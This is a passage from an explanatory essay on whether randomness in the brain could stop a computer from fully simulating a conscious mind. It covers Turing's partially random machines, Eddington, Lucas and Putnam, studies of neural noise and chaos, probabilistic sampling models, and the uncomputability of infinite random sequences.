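# Whether randomness in the brain could prevent a full simulation of consciousness

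## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

To simulate a physical system, a programmer stores numbers that describe the system's state and writes a rule for updating them. Meteorologists do this with the atmosphere. Some researchers hope to do it with a human brain, in enough detail for the simulation to behave as that particular brain would. They call this whole brain emulation. People disagree about whether such a simulation would be conscious. One objection is that the brain has a random element, while a computer does only what its program and data determine, so a computer simulation must leave out some part of a conscious mind.

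The objection is usually stated in a sentence or two. In *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis*, the mathematician Richard Elwes (2012) listed three ways to deny that the mind is computable: it needs an extra metaphysical ingredient, it can do more than any ordinary computer, or it relies essentially on inherent randomness. Elwes thought the mind was more likely to be computable, but he considered randomness the most likely of the three alternatives.

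### Terms

In a random process, the present state fixes only the probabilities of what comes next. A gambler who has £5 and bets £1 on each toss of a fair coin will have £6 or £4 after the next toss, each with probability one half. The law of the process is the rule that gives those probabilities from the present state. A run is one particular history, such as £5, £6, £5, £4. Two gamblers can play under the same law and have quite different runs.

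A simulation of a random process can aim to reproduce one run of the original, event by event, or to generate histories with the same probabilities as the original without repeating what happened in it. Much of the argument depends on which of these two aims people have in mind when they say "simulate".

A number is computable if a computer program can calculate it to any desired precision. Although the digits of π never end, π is computable because a finite program can produce as many of them as anyone asks for. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, the philosopher Jack Copeland explains that most numbers are not computable, because there are only as many programs as whole numbers but strictly more decimal expansions than whole numbers. Most expansions therefore have too little pattern for any program to generate. An endless record of coin tosses would almost certainly be uncomputable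 too.

A pseudo-random generator is a deterministic program that turns a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone with the program and the seed can compute the whole sequence in advance.

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what a toothache feels like. A thermostat presumably has no such experience. Computational functionalism is the view that running the right program is enough for a conscious mind, whatever hardware the program runs on.

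A simulation of a process need not have the properties of that process. The philosopher John Searle has argued this for decades, and Copeland's *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain* describes what follows from his position. According to Searle, a computer could perfectly simulate the brain's activity, just as it could simulate a hurricane or the digestion of a pizza, and the brain would still not be a computer. A simulated hurricane makes nothing wet, and Searle sees no more reason to expect experience from a simulated brain. Functionalists answer that consciousness is more like addition than wetness, since a machine that simulates adding two numbers has added them. This dispute does not depend on randomness, and Searle's objection would apply equally to a deterministic brain. But his distinction does mean that "no computer can simulate a conscious mind" and "no simulation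 is conscious" are separate claims, and someone can reject the first while holding the second.

### The argument and the standard reply

Written out, the argument from randomness has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The brain has a component that its earlier state does not determine.
2. No computer can simulate that component.
3. Consciousness depends on that component.
4. So no computer can fully simulate a conscious mind.

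Step 1 is a claim about biology and physics. Step 2 is a claim about computers, and many people find it obvious. In a Usenet discussion in September 1988, Robert Firth wrote that no Turing machine can output a true random number. A Turing machine is the idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Firth offered his claim as an almost instant disproof of the idea that the universe is a Turing machine, and Lewis (1988) quoted it in a reply, *Randomness, the universe, and Turing machines*. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier joked that anyone who produces random digits by arithmetic is "in a state of sin", a line that Downey (2012) repeats in *Randomness, Computation and Mathematics*.

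The standard reply is that a programmer can separate the random process into a deterministic core and a stream of random numbers. The core is a fixed function that computes the next state from the present state and a random number. The stream carries no information about the state. The computer runs the core, and a pseudo-random generator or a physical source of noise supplies the stream.

For the gambler, the core is a trivial rule that adds £1 if the number is 1 and takes away £1 if it is 0. All the chance is in the stream of 0s and 1s, which doesn't depend on how much money the gambler has. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini gave an informal version of the argument in the comments on the blog post *Randomness and Computation*, pointing out that the outcomes of random steps can serve as inputs to a computation. Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by averaging over many random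 trials, work this way. Pete Mandik, another philosopher in the same exchange, agreed that a random process by itself is not a computation but thought it could well be part of a larger process that is.

According to this objection to step 2, Firth's remark is true but irrelevant, because a simulation that samples from the law does not have to generate its own randomness. A defender of step 2 must argue either that the separation is impossible for brains or that "simulate" should mean reproducing the run.

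The reply does not refute step 3. Someone might hold that experience depends on the random events themselves, for example on their being undetermined or on their happening inside the brain. They could accept everything about cores and streams and still object that the programmer has moved the essential ingredient outside the program and replaced it with something else. As it stands, the reply does not address this objection about what experience is made of, because it deals only with the probabilities of states.

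The Church-Turing thesis is not enough to dismiss step 2. Writers on the mind have often taken it to guarantee that a computer can simulate anything described precisely enough, including brains. Copeland calls this the Church-Turing fallacy and finds it in Searle, in Paul and Patricia Churchland and in the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird. The thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a human clerk can calculate by rote with pencil and paper. It has no bearing on whether brains are limited to steps such a clerk could carry out. For example, no clerk can throw a die by rote. Giving the clerk a die solves the problem, but this is another instance of the separation. So the reply to step 2 has to rely on the separation itself, and whether brains permit it is partly an empirical matter.

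### Eddington and the will

Earlier versions of the argument were about free will. Quantum mechanics, developed in the 1920s, predicts only probabilities for many events. The astronomer Arthur Eddington applied this to the mind in his bestseller *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928). He argued that physics no longer required belief in deterministic laws, and that the future contains elements that no data could predict, even in principle. He concluded that nothing in the physical world settles in advance what a brain will decide, and that science can drop its objection to free will. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes the main passages in a chapter on Turing and free will.

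That is step 1, but Eddington did not go on to say that chance makes a mind. He thought that leaving the mind at the mercy of impulses with no causal antecedents would be an affront to its dignity. He proposed that the mind itself decides what certain atoms in the brain will do, and does so across large groups of them, so as to "tamper with the odds on atomic behaviour". He admitted that this involved some degree of supernaturalism and called it one of the most dubious points in the theory of mind and matter.

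If a will shifts the odds, then the probabilities physicists assign to atoms are wrong inside brains, and randomness matters only because it lets the will act. In the modern argument there is no such influence, and the chance events themselves are supposed to matter.

Turing read Eddington as a schoolboy. Proudfoot reports that he borrowed the book from the Sherborne School library in spring 1929 and again in summer 1930, for nearly three months in all. Turing's unpublished essay "Nature of Spirit", whose exact date is unknown, describes much the same picture, in which a will determines the action of atoms, probably in a small portion of the brain, and the rest of the body amplifies the result. By the late 1940s Turing no longer wrote about spirit and treated the random element as a piece of engineering.

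### Turing's machines with a random element

In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", reprinted in Copeland's *The Essential Turing* (2004), Turing defined a partially random machine as one that at some points chooses among several possible operations by a random process. A machine that never does this is "determined". Turing also described an "apparently partially random" machine, which is strictly determined but looks random from outside. His example was a machine that uses the digits of π wherever a partially random machine would throw dice. Copeland's examples are Enigma and the Lorenz SZ 40, two German cipher machines of the Second World War whose output looks haphazard to anyone without the settings.

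In the same report, Turing worked through the example of a machine that learns from reward and punishment by filling in an incomplete table of instructions. Where the table has no entry, the machine chooses 0 or 1 at random and records the choice as tentative. A "pain" signal erases all the tentative entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. To work out the machine's behaviour by hand, Turing found it convenient to write down a row of random digits first and consult it whenever the table called for a random choice. This separates a deterministic core, the table, from the stream, the row of digits. Turing used the separation for bookkeeping and did not suggest that it answered any philosophical worry.

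Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the Turing test, returned to the idea under the name "digital computer with a random element". Such a computer might have an instruction to throw a die and put the result in store 1000. Turing remarked that some people would say the machine had free will, but declined to use the phrase. Downey takes this passage as a sign that Turing thought of randomness as physical and knew that a computation cannot generate it. Downey may be right, but in the next sentence Turing observed that one cannot normally tell from watching a machine whether it has a random element, since the digits of π can produce a similar effect.

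A less famous passage in Turing's 1950 paper is closer to the present question. It considers the objection that a digital machine cannot mimic the nervous system, because the nervous system is continuous and a tiny error in the size given for one nerve impulse may make a large difference later. Turing replied with the example of a differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine whose answers are slightly inexact. A digital computer could not predict exactly what a given analyser would print. But if asked for the value of π, it could choose at random among values such as 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

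| Answer printed | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3.12 | 0.05 |
| 3.13 | 0.15 |
| 3.14 | 0.55 |
| 3.15 | 0.19 |
| 3.16 | 0.06 |

Turing proposed sampling from a probability distribution instead of reproducing a particular run. This is plainly enough for a test of behaviour, but he did not claim that it was enough for anything more.

In a talk from about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Turing suggested giving each learning machine a tape with a random series of 0s and 1s to guide its choices, so that its experiences would not completely determine its behaviour. The experimenter could also steer a machine's development by faking the digits at ten chosen places on the tape. About one in 1,024 (2^10) machines with unaltered tapes would have the same ten digits by chance and do at least as well. Once the random digits are on a tape, someone can copy, replay or alter them, which nobody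 can do with the randomness in a living brain.

### The 1951 broadcast

Turing (1951) connected Eddington's argument to computers in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951. Turing's main argument was that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right program it can do the work of any rival calculating machine. A computer can therefore imitate a brain if the brain is a sort of machine. This assumes that the computer is fast enough and has enough storage, probably at least a hundred times that of the Manchester machine of the day. It also assumes that the brain's behaviour can in principle be predicted by calculation. Turing noted that nobody knows how to do this calculation, and that Eddington had argued from the indeterminacy principle of quantum mechanics that such prediction is impossible even in theory. Turing never answered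 Eddington's objection.

Later in the broadcast, Turing discussed free will. He suggested that either the feeling of freedom is an illusion, or people are free but their behaviour doesn't show it. In the second case, a machine that imitates a person, however well, is "a mere sham". Turing did not know how to decide between the two, but he thought that a machine imitating a brain must appear free either way. One could arrange this by making its behaviour depend on something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He added that this was "not really even necessary", because engineers can easily design machines that look random to anyone who doesn't know how they are built.

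### What did Turing concede?

Historians have argued over how much of this amounts to admitting that a computer might be unable to simulate the brain, most sharply Copeland and Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer. In a 2000 article in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Copeland argued that no universal Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of a digital computer with unlimited storage and a random element, and accused Hodges of overlooking this. By then Copeland had also linked the random element to the "oracle", a black box in Turing's 1938 doctoral thesis that returns, by unspecified means, answers no Turing machine can compute.

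Hodges (2000), in *Uncomputability in the work of Alan Turing and Roger Penrose*, replied that Turing never made that connection, and that Turing's examples suggest a computable pseudo-random sequence would work just as well. Hodges (2002), in *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?*, added that Turing had said outright that an oracle cannot be a machine, and that Turing's 1950 case for machine intelligence requires only a finite machine with a fixed amount of storage.

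Copeland has a point about the mathematics, since an endless run of truly random digits is almost certainly uncomputable, though a theorem of 1956 severely limits what a machine gains from such digits. The texts support Hodges on what Turing believed. In 1948, 1950 and 1951, Turing introduced a random element and said almost immediately that a deterministic substitute would work. Of the four proposals, only the random tape lacks that qualification.

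Hodges makes one exception, for the sentence about Eddington, which he considers the only one in Turing's work that points towards something physical that a Turing machine may be unable to capture. Turing did not appeal to pseudo-random imitation there, although he says later in the same talk that the roulette wheel is unnecessary. The most likely explanation is that the two passages concern different kinds of imitation. The universality argument requires the computer to calculate what the other machine would do. For a random machine, that means reproducing its run, and quantum indeterminacy is a real obstacle to doing so. Appearing to have free will requires only behaviour of the right general kind, which a pseudo-random generator can supply. Turing never says that this weaker imitation would be enough for the universality argument, although his 1950 discussion of the differential analyser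 comes close.

Hodges also suspects that Turing kept thinking about the problem. In 1953 and 1954, the last year or so of his life, Turing was trying to devise a new quantum mechanics. Hodges thinks it was probably meant to make measurement predictable, which would close the loophole. This is a conjecture about unfinished work, based mostly on a few letters. The physicist Roger Penrose later took the opposite approach and looked for an uncomputable law in quantum measurement.

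The one piece of testimony about Turing's view of actual brains comes from the mathematician Max Newman, his colleague at Manchester. Many years after Turing died, Newman told an interviewer that Turing firmly believed human brains contain a "roulette wheel" of some kind. Copeland infers that Turing took the brain to be a partially random machine, but adds that nobody knows whether Turing would have based free will on that randomness. A recollection from so long afterwards is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, Turing accepted step 1 and did not think it prevented a machine from passing for a person.

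Proudfoot thinks it is a mistake to look for Turing's answer in indeterminism. A machine with a roulette wheel could have acted differently, but only in the sense that the wheel could have stopped elsewhere, which is not what people mean by a free choice. On Proudfoot's reading, Turing treated free will as an "emotional concept", a phrase he had used for intelligence. Whether the concept applies depends partly on how normal observers respond, much as whether something is red depends partly on how it looks to people with normal sight. A deterministic machine that surprises its teacher can then count as free, and its freedom is as real as the redness of an apple, whose atoms have no colour.

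This explains well why Turing said the roulette wheel was unnecessary. It fits the "mere sham" sentence less well, because there Turing allowed for a freedom that behaviour does not reveal. It is also hard to apply to consciousness, since one can believe that being free depends partly on how others see you, but it is much harder to believe this of having a toothache. In the 1950 paper Turing discussed the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of emotions felt and "not by the chance fall of symbols". Jefferson, an opponent of thinking machines, thus associated chance with machines rather than minds. Turing answered that anyone who distrusts behaviour so completely should doubt other people's minds too. He conceded that there is a mystery about consciousness but set it aside as irrelevant to the imitation game, whereas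 step 3 in its modern form is about consciousness itself.

### Lucas and Putnam

Two later philosophers, on opposite sides of the question whether minds are machines, both found room for chance inside a machine.

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued against mechanism using Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains a sentence it can neither prove nor disprove. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, and hence that the mind is not a Turing machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* records numerous objections to this conclusion. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (1961) considered whether a machine could escape this argument by using a randomising device. Such a machine could settle some of its choices by counting how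 many radium atoms had disintegrated in the past half-minute. Lucas found it plausible that brains are open to random effects too, for instance from a stray cosmic ray. He concluded that a machine with a randomising device is no longer completely determinist but is still "entirely mechanistic".

Lucas thinks the device changes nothing because a machine doing mathematics can leave to chance only the choice among permissible steps. It may pick at random which common factor to cancel from a fraction, but it may not cancel a number that is not a factor. Whatever the radium does, everything the machine could prove therefore belongs to one formal system, and Gödel's theorem still applies to that system. So Lucas, an outspoken critic of the computer model of mind, declined to use the argument from randomness against it.

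Hilary Putnam supported mechanism and did more than anyone to found functionalism, a view of the mind modelled on computers. His version does not require the mind to be deterministic, so step 1 alone does not refute it. In his best-known statement of the view, a 1967 paper now usually printed as "The Nature of Mental States", Putnam defined mental states using a probabilistic automaton. This is a device like a Turing machine, except that its table gives, for each state and input, the probabilities of the possible next states. A deterministic machine is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. On Putnam's hypothesis, to be in pain is to be in a state with a particular set of probable connections to sensory inputs, behaviour and the other states.

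Evidence that neurons are noisy is therefore no evidence against Putnam's version of functionalism, which allowed for randomness from the beginning. His machine table gives the probability of each transition between states but doesn't specify which transitions will actually occur. Two creatures with the same table and the same inputs can therefore go through different sequences of states, and each will be in pain whenever it is in the state that the table identifies as pain, regardless of which random events led to it. A defender of step 3 who thinks that the random events themselves matter has to deny this.

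## How random is the brain?

According to step 1 of the argument, the brain has a component that its earlier state does not determine. When an animal sees the same picture twice, the neurons in its visual cortex fire at different times and often in different numbers. This variation could come from chance events among a neuron's own molecules, input from unrecorded neurons, or a small difference in the neuron's starting state, and not all of these would support step 1.

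### Where noise enters a neuron

A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, and input from other neurons raises or lowers it. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond that travels along a thin fibre called the axon. The axon's branches end at synapses, where a spike can release a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which changes the voltage of the next neuron. Many of these steps involve few molecules, and heat keeps molecules in constant random motion.

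The current in a spike flows through ion channels, proteins with a pore that is either open or shut. The voltage sets the probability that a channel is open, but thermal motion makes each channel open and shut at unpredictable moments. If N channels open independently and each is open half the time, the number open at any moment typically differs from the average by a fraction 1/√N, which is 0.1% for a million channels and 10% for a hundred. The squid's giant axon, up to a millimetre across, has so many channels that it seems to work deterministically.

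Most local connections in the cortex run through axons that average about 0.3 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across. In axons thinner than that, a single sodium channel that opens by chance can trigger a spike without any input. These spontaneous spikes become exponentially more frequent as diameter shrinks, and an axon much thinner than 0.1 micrometres would be useless for signalling. The thinnest axons in any species are about that size, so this channel noise may limit how compact a brain's wiring can evolve to be.

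Spike timing can be imprecise even with many ion channels, because it depends on the few that are open near the threshold rather than the many that open at the peak. In a simulated axon 0.2 micrometres across, with a million channels and the same input on every trial, the timing of spikes far from the cell body varied by milliseconds.

Synapses are even noisier. They store neurotransmitter in vesicles, packets of roughly 2,000 molecules, and a spike releases a vesicle only some of the time. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance* (Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham, 2020) puts the release probability at 0.2 to 0.8 for synapses in the brain, with measurements in living animals towards the low end. If ten spikes reach a cell almost together, typically between two and eight of them release neurotransmitter. For one type of connection between large cells deep in the cortex, *Cortical reliability amid noise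 and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) gives a release probability of about 50% in slices of tissue but only about 10% in the living brain. At 10%, all ten spikes would fail to release any neurotransmitter about one time in three. When a vesicle releases its contents, the size of the response typically varies by 20% or more of its average, and vesicles occasionally release with no spike at all.

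Heat also agitates the ions that carry the current, as it does the electrons in any resistor. The resulting voltage noise is about a thousand times smaller than channel noise, so thermal motion affects a neuron mainly through its channels and vesicles. *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* reviews earlier work and ranks the random arrival of synaptic input as the largest source of noise, followed by ion channels. *Stochasticity in action potential backpropagation* proposes that spikes travelling backwards into a neuron's input branches, the dendrites, vary randomly in size by the time they reach the outer branches, which would add to the noise in neural processing.

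### How precisely a neuron repeats itself

Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, tested whether these sources of noise make a neuron's firing random. Working with slices of rat cortex, they blocked the synapses with drugs, injected the same current directly into a single cell up to 25 times, and checked whether the spikes came at the same moments.

With a constant current lasting 0.9 seconds, the cells fired about the same number of spikes on each trial, but the timing of the first spike varied by about 0.6 milliseconds and that of the last by about 31 milliseconds. Mainen and Sejnowski then added rapid, computer-generated random fluctuations resembling the input a neuron receives in a living brain, and replayed the same fluctuations on every trial. All ten cells could now fire nearly all their spikes in clusters less than a millisecond wide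 across trials, and the timing stayed precise to the end of the trial. Occasionally a spike was missing or shifted by tens of milliseconds.

Under constant current, the timing of each spike depends on the timing of the previous one, so small errors accumulate. Under a fluctuating current, a sharp rise triggers a spike at nearly the same moment regardless of earlier errors. The modelling study *Reliability of spike timing is a general property of spiking model neurons* (2003) reports that a neuron may also have several stable responses to the same input, with its starting state determining which one occurs. Responses can therefore differ between trials for reasons other than noise.

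Mainen and Sejnowski deliberately excluded synapses, so their result applies only to how a neuron turns current into spikes, but it does narrow down the source of the variability. Holt, Softky and colleagues (1996) compared neurons in slices with neurons in living animals and found that firing was highly variable only in the living animals. They concluded that the spiking mechanism is not noisy there either, which leaves the neuron's input as the source of the variability.

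Some of that input seems random only because the experimenter hasn't tracked what the animal is doing. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice that were using their whiskers to feel for objects. More than 70% of the spikes came in brief periods just after a whisker made contact, so an experimenter who ignored the whiskers would have mistaken much of this activity for noise. Neuroscientists often compare spike counts with a Poisson process, in which spikes occur independently at random and the variance of the count equals its mean. The responses to touch varied less than that, and often as little as was mathematically possible. Some variance is unavoidable because a neuron that averages half a spike per touch has to fire a whole number of spikes each time.

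### What one extra spike does

Random failures at synapses would matter little if the brain averaged them out. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) tested whether the cortex dampens or amplifies small disturbances. They recorded from living rats, in the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron leads to about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connects to, and they also detected the resulting rise in firing nearby.

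From this they calculated that the amplification must produce voltage variations of about 2.2 to 4.5 mV that are unrelated to any stimulus, which they called "pure noise". In their view, this makes the exact timing of spikes in the cortex mostly too unreliable to carry information, so the brain probably relies on firing rates. But by "noise" they mean variation that carries no information, and a fully deterministic network could amplify an extra spike in the same way.

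In January 2026, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues published a related experiment in awake mice, in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*. They used patterned laser light to add spikes to single neurons in the visual cortex, typically one to seven within 132 milliseconds, while a microscope tracked 100 to 300 neighbours. They tested 54 neurons, with about 100 to 150 trials each. About 15% of the neighbours fired more in response, and fewer than 1% fired less. Earlier estimates were that a spike influences fewer than 1% of nearby neurons. Doubling the number of added spikes increased the response of the affected neighbours by only about a fifth.

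Ribeiro and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify which neuron they had stimulated, using only the activity of the other neurons. The classifiers did far better than chance, so the disturbance left a detectable trace in that activity. This is some evidence against treating every amplified disturbance as pure noise, though a short burst of spikes is easier to detect than the single spike in the rat experiment. Both experiments are evidence that small events can have widespread effects. If so, a vesicle that happens not to release could affect many other neurons within a fraction of a second.

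### Restarting the same brain tissue

The ideal test of the brain's randomness would return a brain to exactly the same state and let it run again. Nobody can do this with a living brain, but Nolte and colleagues did it with a detailed simulation of a small piece of rat cortex containing 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. The simulation included random release failures and spontaneous releases at every synapse, random channel openings in 1,137 irregularly firing neurons, and a weak noisy current in every cell.

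Researchers saved the complete state of a simulated circuit at one moment and restarted it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages of individual neurons differed between the two runs more than half as much as they would between unrelated runs. A slight resemblance lasted for about 400 milliseconds. The runs differed mostly in the exact timing of spikes, since the number of spikes that most neurons fired varied much less than in a Poisson process.

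Even when the researchers fixed the random numbers, making the simulation deterministic, adding a single spike to one neuron still made the runs separate, although more slowly. A tiny pulse of current that shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually had nearly the same effect. The circuit is therefore chaotic, meaning that very small differences grow until the two runs have little in common.

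Next, they removed the chaos but kept the noise by giving each neuron a recording of its input from an earlier run, so that changes in its firing could not affect other neurons. Voltages still varied, but less than in the connected network, so in the full circuit noise keeps producing small differences and the network amplifies them. Random release at synapses accounted for most of the speed at which the runs separated. Any other source of noise would have to change the voltage by more than about 1 mV to make them separate faster.

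Sensory input made the circuit far more reliable. The researchers fed in spike trains recorded in a rat's thalamus, which relays signals from the whiskers to the cortex. Some neurons then fired at the same times in every run, to within milliseconds, even though thalamic fibres made up at most 7% of the connections onto neurons in any layer examined. Most of this reliability disappeared when the researchers replaced the signals between neurons with replayed spontaneous activity. So the connections that amplify noise can also spread a reliable response. Voltages in different runs still diverged about as fast as they did without the input, but the input kept them within a narrower range.

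The model simulates only a small piece of tissue and omits some sources of noise in a real brain. But it gives a plausible answer to a puzzle from the experiments, which is how a cortex that amplifies single spikes can also respond precisely to a touch.

### Chaos, noise and indeterminism

The results so far involve three kinds of unpredictability, and only one of them is a matter of physical law.

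A chaotic system can be completely deterministic, with the same starting state always leading to the same history. Suppose that an error in the description of a chaotic circuit doubles every 10 milliseconds. An error of one part in a billion then takes about 30 doublings, or 300 milliseconds, to become as large as the quantity itself. A thousandfold improvement in measurement adds only another 100 milliseconds. The recent paper *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits* models irregular firing in the visual cortex as deterministic chaos, which can produce such firing without any explicit source of noise.

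Molecular noise is unpredictable because a description in terms of voltages and synaptic strengths leaves out the positions and speeds of individual molecules. Whether a vesicle releases its neurotransmitter after a spike may depend on exactly where a few calcium ions are, and a neuroscientist who doesn't know this can give only a probability. If molecules obeyed Newton's laws, however, their earlier positions and speeds would determine whether the vesicle releases, just as the details of a throw determine how a die lands.

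A process is indeterministic if even a complete description of every particle leaves more than one future possible. None of the experiments above tests for this, and repeating them more carefully would not help, because no laboratory can return every molecule to its earlier position. Palmer and O'Shea (2014), in *Neuronal noise as a physical resource for human cognition*, trace channel noise to quantum events, but whether that makes the noise indeterministic is a question for physics that recordings from neurons cannot answer.

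Step 1 is therefore well supported if "state" means the voltages, connections and spikes that appear in models of the brain, because the brain is a random process at that level. If "state" means a complete physical description, step 1 may still be true, but neuroscientists haven't shown it.

The variability of neurons could come from molecular events that are truly undetermined or from events determined by details that nobody can measure. These are easy to confuse because chaos in the cortex can amplify either kind of event into different patterns of spikes, and the spikes would look the same in both cases. Anyone who bases an argument about consciousness on this variability therefore has to explain whether experience needs truly undetermined events or only events that nobody can predict from the voltages.

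### Is the noise useful?

The brain might depend on its noise, which would make step 3 of the argument more plausible. Rusakov and colleagues describe one way noise can help a neuron. If an input is slightly too weak to reach the threshold, the neuron never fires and passes on no information. Added noise sometimes pushes the voltage over the threshold, an effect physicists call stochastic resonance. In a simulated cell with 50 synapses, a 5% variation in synaptic strength made a nearly silent neuron fire fairly reliably.

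But making the simulated cell more excitable worked even better. Rusakov and colleagues conclude that the best way to transmit information is to reduce noise as far as possible and then adjust the threshold. Because learning keeps changing synapse strengths, a real brain may never get its thresholds quite right, and some noise could be a useful safeguard. Unreliable synapses also save energy. They transmit the most information per release when the release probability is about 0.2 to 0.8, the range experimenters find in the brain.

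Palmer and O'Shea suggest that the brain switches between a deterministic mode for concentrated reasoning and a low-energy mode in which noise in thin axons produces new ideas. They compare this to computer programs that search for a short route between many cities, where random changes can help the search escape a poor solution. They also claim that noise works better the less an algorithm can imitate it. But as they acknowledge, these programs normally use pseudo-random numbers, and their paper reports no experiment in which physical noise solved a problem better than a good imitation. They compare noise with simple forms of chaos, which are not the best imitation available.

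More recent work also looks for benefits of noise. *Emergent functions of noise-driven spontaneous activity* suggests that noise helps a network to optimise itself and consolidate memories. *Noise in Cognition* argues that computational noise is a major reason people's behaviour varies, and asks whether this noise is entirely a defect. The most detailed proposal of this kind is that neurons use their variability to represent probabilities.

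### Sampling from probabilities

If you glimpse an animal at dusk, the evidence might make it 70% likely to be a cat and 30% likely to be a fox. According to the sampling hypothesis, the brain represents this by switching between a "cat" pattern of activity and a "fox" pattern, spending 70% of the time in the first, rather than by having some neurons store the two numbers. Other parts of the brain can then recover the probabilities from the share of time each pattern is active. Variability between trials would be part of how the brain deals with uncertainty, and noise would keep the patterns changing.

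A standard model of this is the Boltzmann machine, a network of units that are each on (1) or off (0). When a unit updates, it adds up its input h from the others and switches on with probability

P(on) = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)).

A unit with an input of 0 has a probability of one half of being on, and an input of 0.85 raises this to about 0.7. The connections determine how often each overall pattern of on and off units occurs. For two units joined by a connection of strength 1, with no other input, both are on about 47.5% of the time, and each of the other three patterns occurs about 17.5% of the time. Training adjusts the connections until these frequencies match the probabilities the network should represent.

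It is uncertain whether the brain does anything like this. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) lists many studies in this tradition, including evidence that people often make judgments as though they had drawn only a few samples. *Sampling on Discrete Spaces with Temporal Point Processes* (2026), which proposes a new network of this type, notes that there are still few detailed models of how neurons could do it.

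If the hypothesis is right, the brain needs a lot of irregular activity. Jordan, Petrovici and colleagues (2017), in *Deterministic networks for probabilistic computing*, doubted that molecular noise could provide it. They point out that channel noise changes the voltage by microvolts, while sampling models need changes of millivolts. Spontaneous releases of neurotransmitter, they add, are too rare. Synaptic responses vary enough, but their variation depends on the state of the network, whereas most sampling models assume independent noise. So they asked whether other neurons could supply the noise.

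They first replaced each random unit with a deterministic one that switches on whenever its input plus added noise exceeds zero. When each unit had its own noise source, the network closely approximated a Boltzmann machine. But a brain has limited space, so its neurons have to share noise sources. In one test, 100 units each received noise from 200 of the same 222 sources, so any two units shared about 180. The units then tended to switch together, and the network produced its patterns of activity with substantially wrong frequencies, however long it ran.

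Finally, Jordan and colleagues replaced the random sources with a second network of deterministic units, some excitatory and some inhibitory. When activity in this network rises, the inhibitory units push it back down. This creates correlations between its units that largely cancel the correlations caused by units in the main network sharing the same noise sources. The error fell almost to the level achieved with separate random sources, and a few hundred deterministic units could supply noise to networks of thousands. The method also worked for a network that had learned to generate handwritten digits, with even digits twice as frequent as odd ones. It failed when the noise-generating network was so densely connected that its activity froze.

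In these tests the units were deterministic but updated at random times, so some chance remained. Jordan and colleagues obtained similar results with more realistic spiking neurons, which fire when their voltage reaches a threshold. They suggest that a brain might not need a separate noise generator, because one network's ordinary activity could serve as noise for another. *Stochasticity from function* (2018), subtitled "why the Bayesian brain may need no noise", develops this idea with groups of deterministic spiking networks that feed irregular activity to one another. Learning adjusts their connections to compensate for correlations in that activity.

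Sampling can even work without anything that looks random. *The Lagrangian Brain* also describes herding, a technique in which a deterministic rule tracks accumulated errors and selects the next state to correct them. For the cat and the fox, one could add 0.7 to a running total at each step. Whenever the total reaches 1, one would choose "cat" and subtract 1, and otherwise one would choose "fox". After T steps, the number of cats is within one of 0.7T, so the error in the frequency is at most 1/T. With independent random choices, the typical error shrinks only as 1/√T.

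Perception could therefore depend on sampling without depending on chance. The models show that deterministic activity can produce patterns with the right frequencies, although they don't show where a living brain gets its irregularity. A network with a substitute source of noise also doesn't go through the same sequence of patterns as the original. Jordan and colleagues judged success by how often each pattern appeared over a long period, which tests whether the network samples from the right probability distribution, not whether it reproduces a particular run.

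## Can a computer simulate a random process?

Step 2 of the argument is that no computer can simulate the brain's random component. Whether this is true depends on whether "simulate" means reproducing a particular run of the process or generating a new run with the same probabilities. Suppose a synapse releases neurotransmitter after each spike with probability 0.3, regardless of what it did before. Over 20 spikes, it might release neurotransmitter after the 2nd, 7th, 8th, 13th, 15th and 19th.

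If the releases are undetermined, no program can reliably reproduce the run without a record of it. The best strategy is to predict "no release" every time, which is right for all 20 spikes about once in 1,250 attempts. For 1,000 spikes, the chance is about 1 in 10^155. But a program can sample from the probability law with one line of code, which draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and simulates a release if the number is below 0.3. The program needs random numbers, or numbers that can stand in for them.

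### Endless runs and finite ones

People who call randomness uncomputable are usually referring to infinite sequences. A short calculation shows that tossing a coin forever would almost certainly produce a sequence that no program can print.

If a fair coin is tossed forever, the probability that some computer program prints the whole sequence of results is zero. To show this, we can number all the programs that print endless sequences of 0s and 1s, then compare program 1 with the first 21 tosses, program 2 with the first 22, and program k with the first 20 + k. Program k matches with probability 1/2^(20+k). These probabilities add up to 1/2^20, so the chance that any program matches is below one in a million. Replacing 20 with a larger number makes this chance as small as we like. *Physical Computability Theses*, by Copeland and Shagrir, credits the logician Alonzo Church with showing in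 1940 that every infinite, genuinely random sequence is uncomputable.

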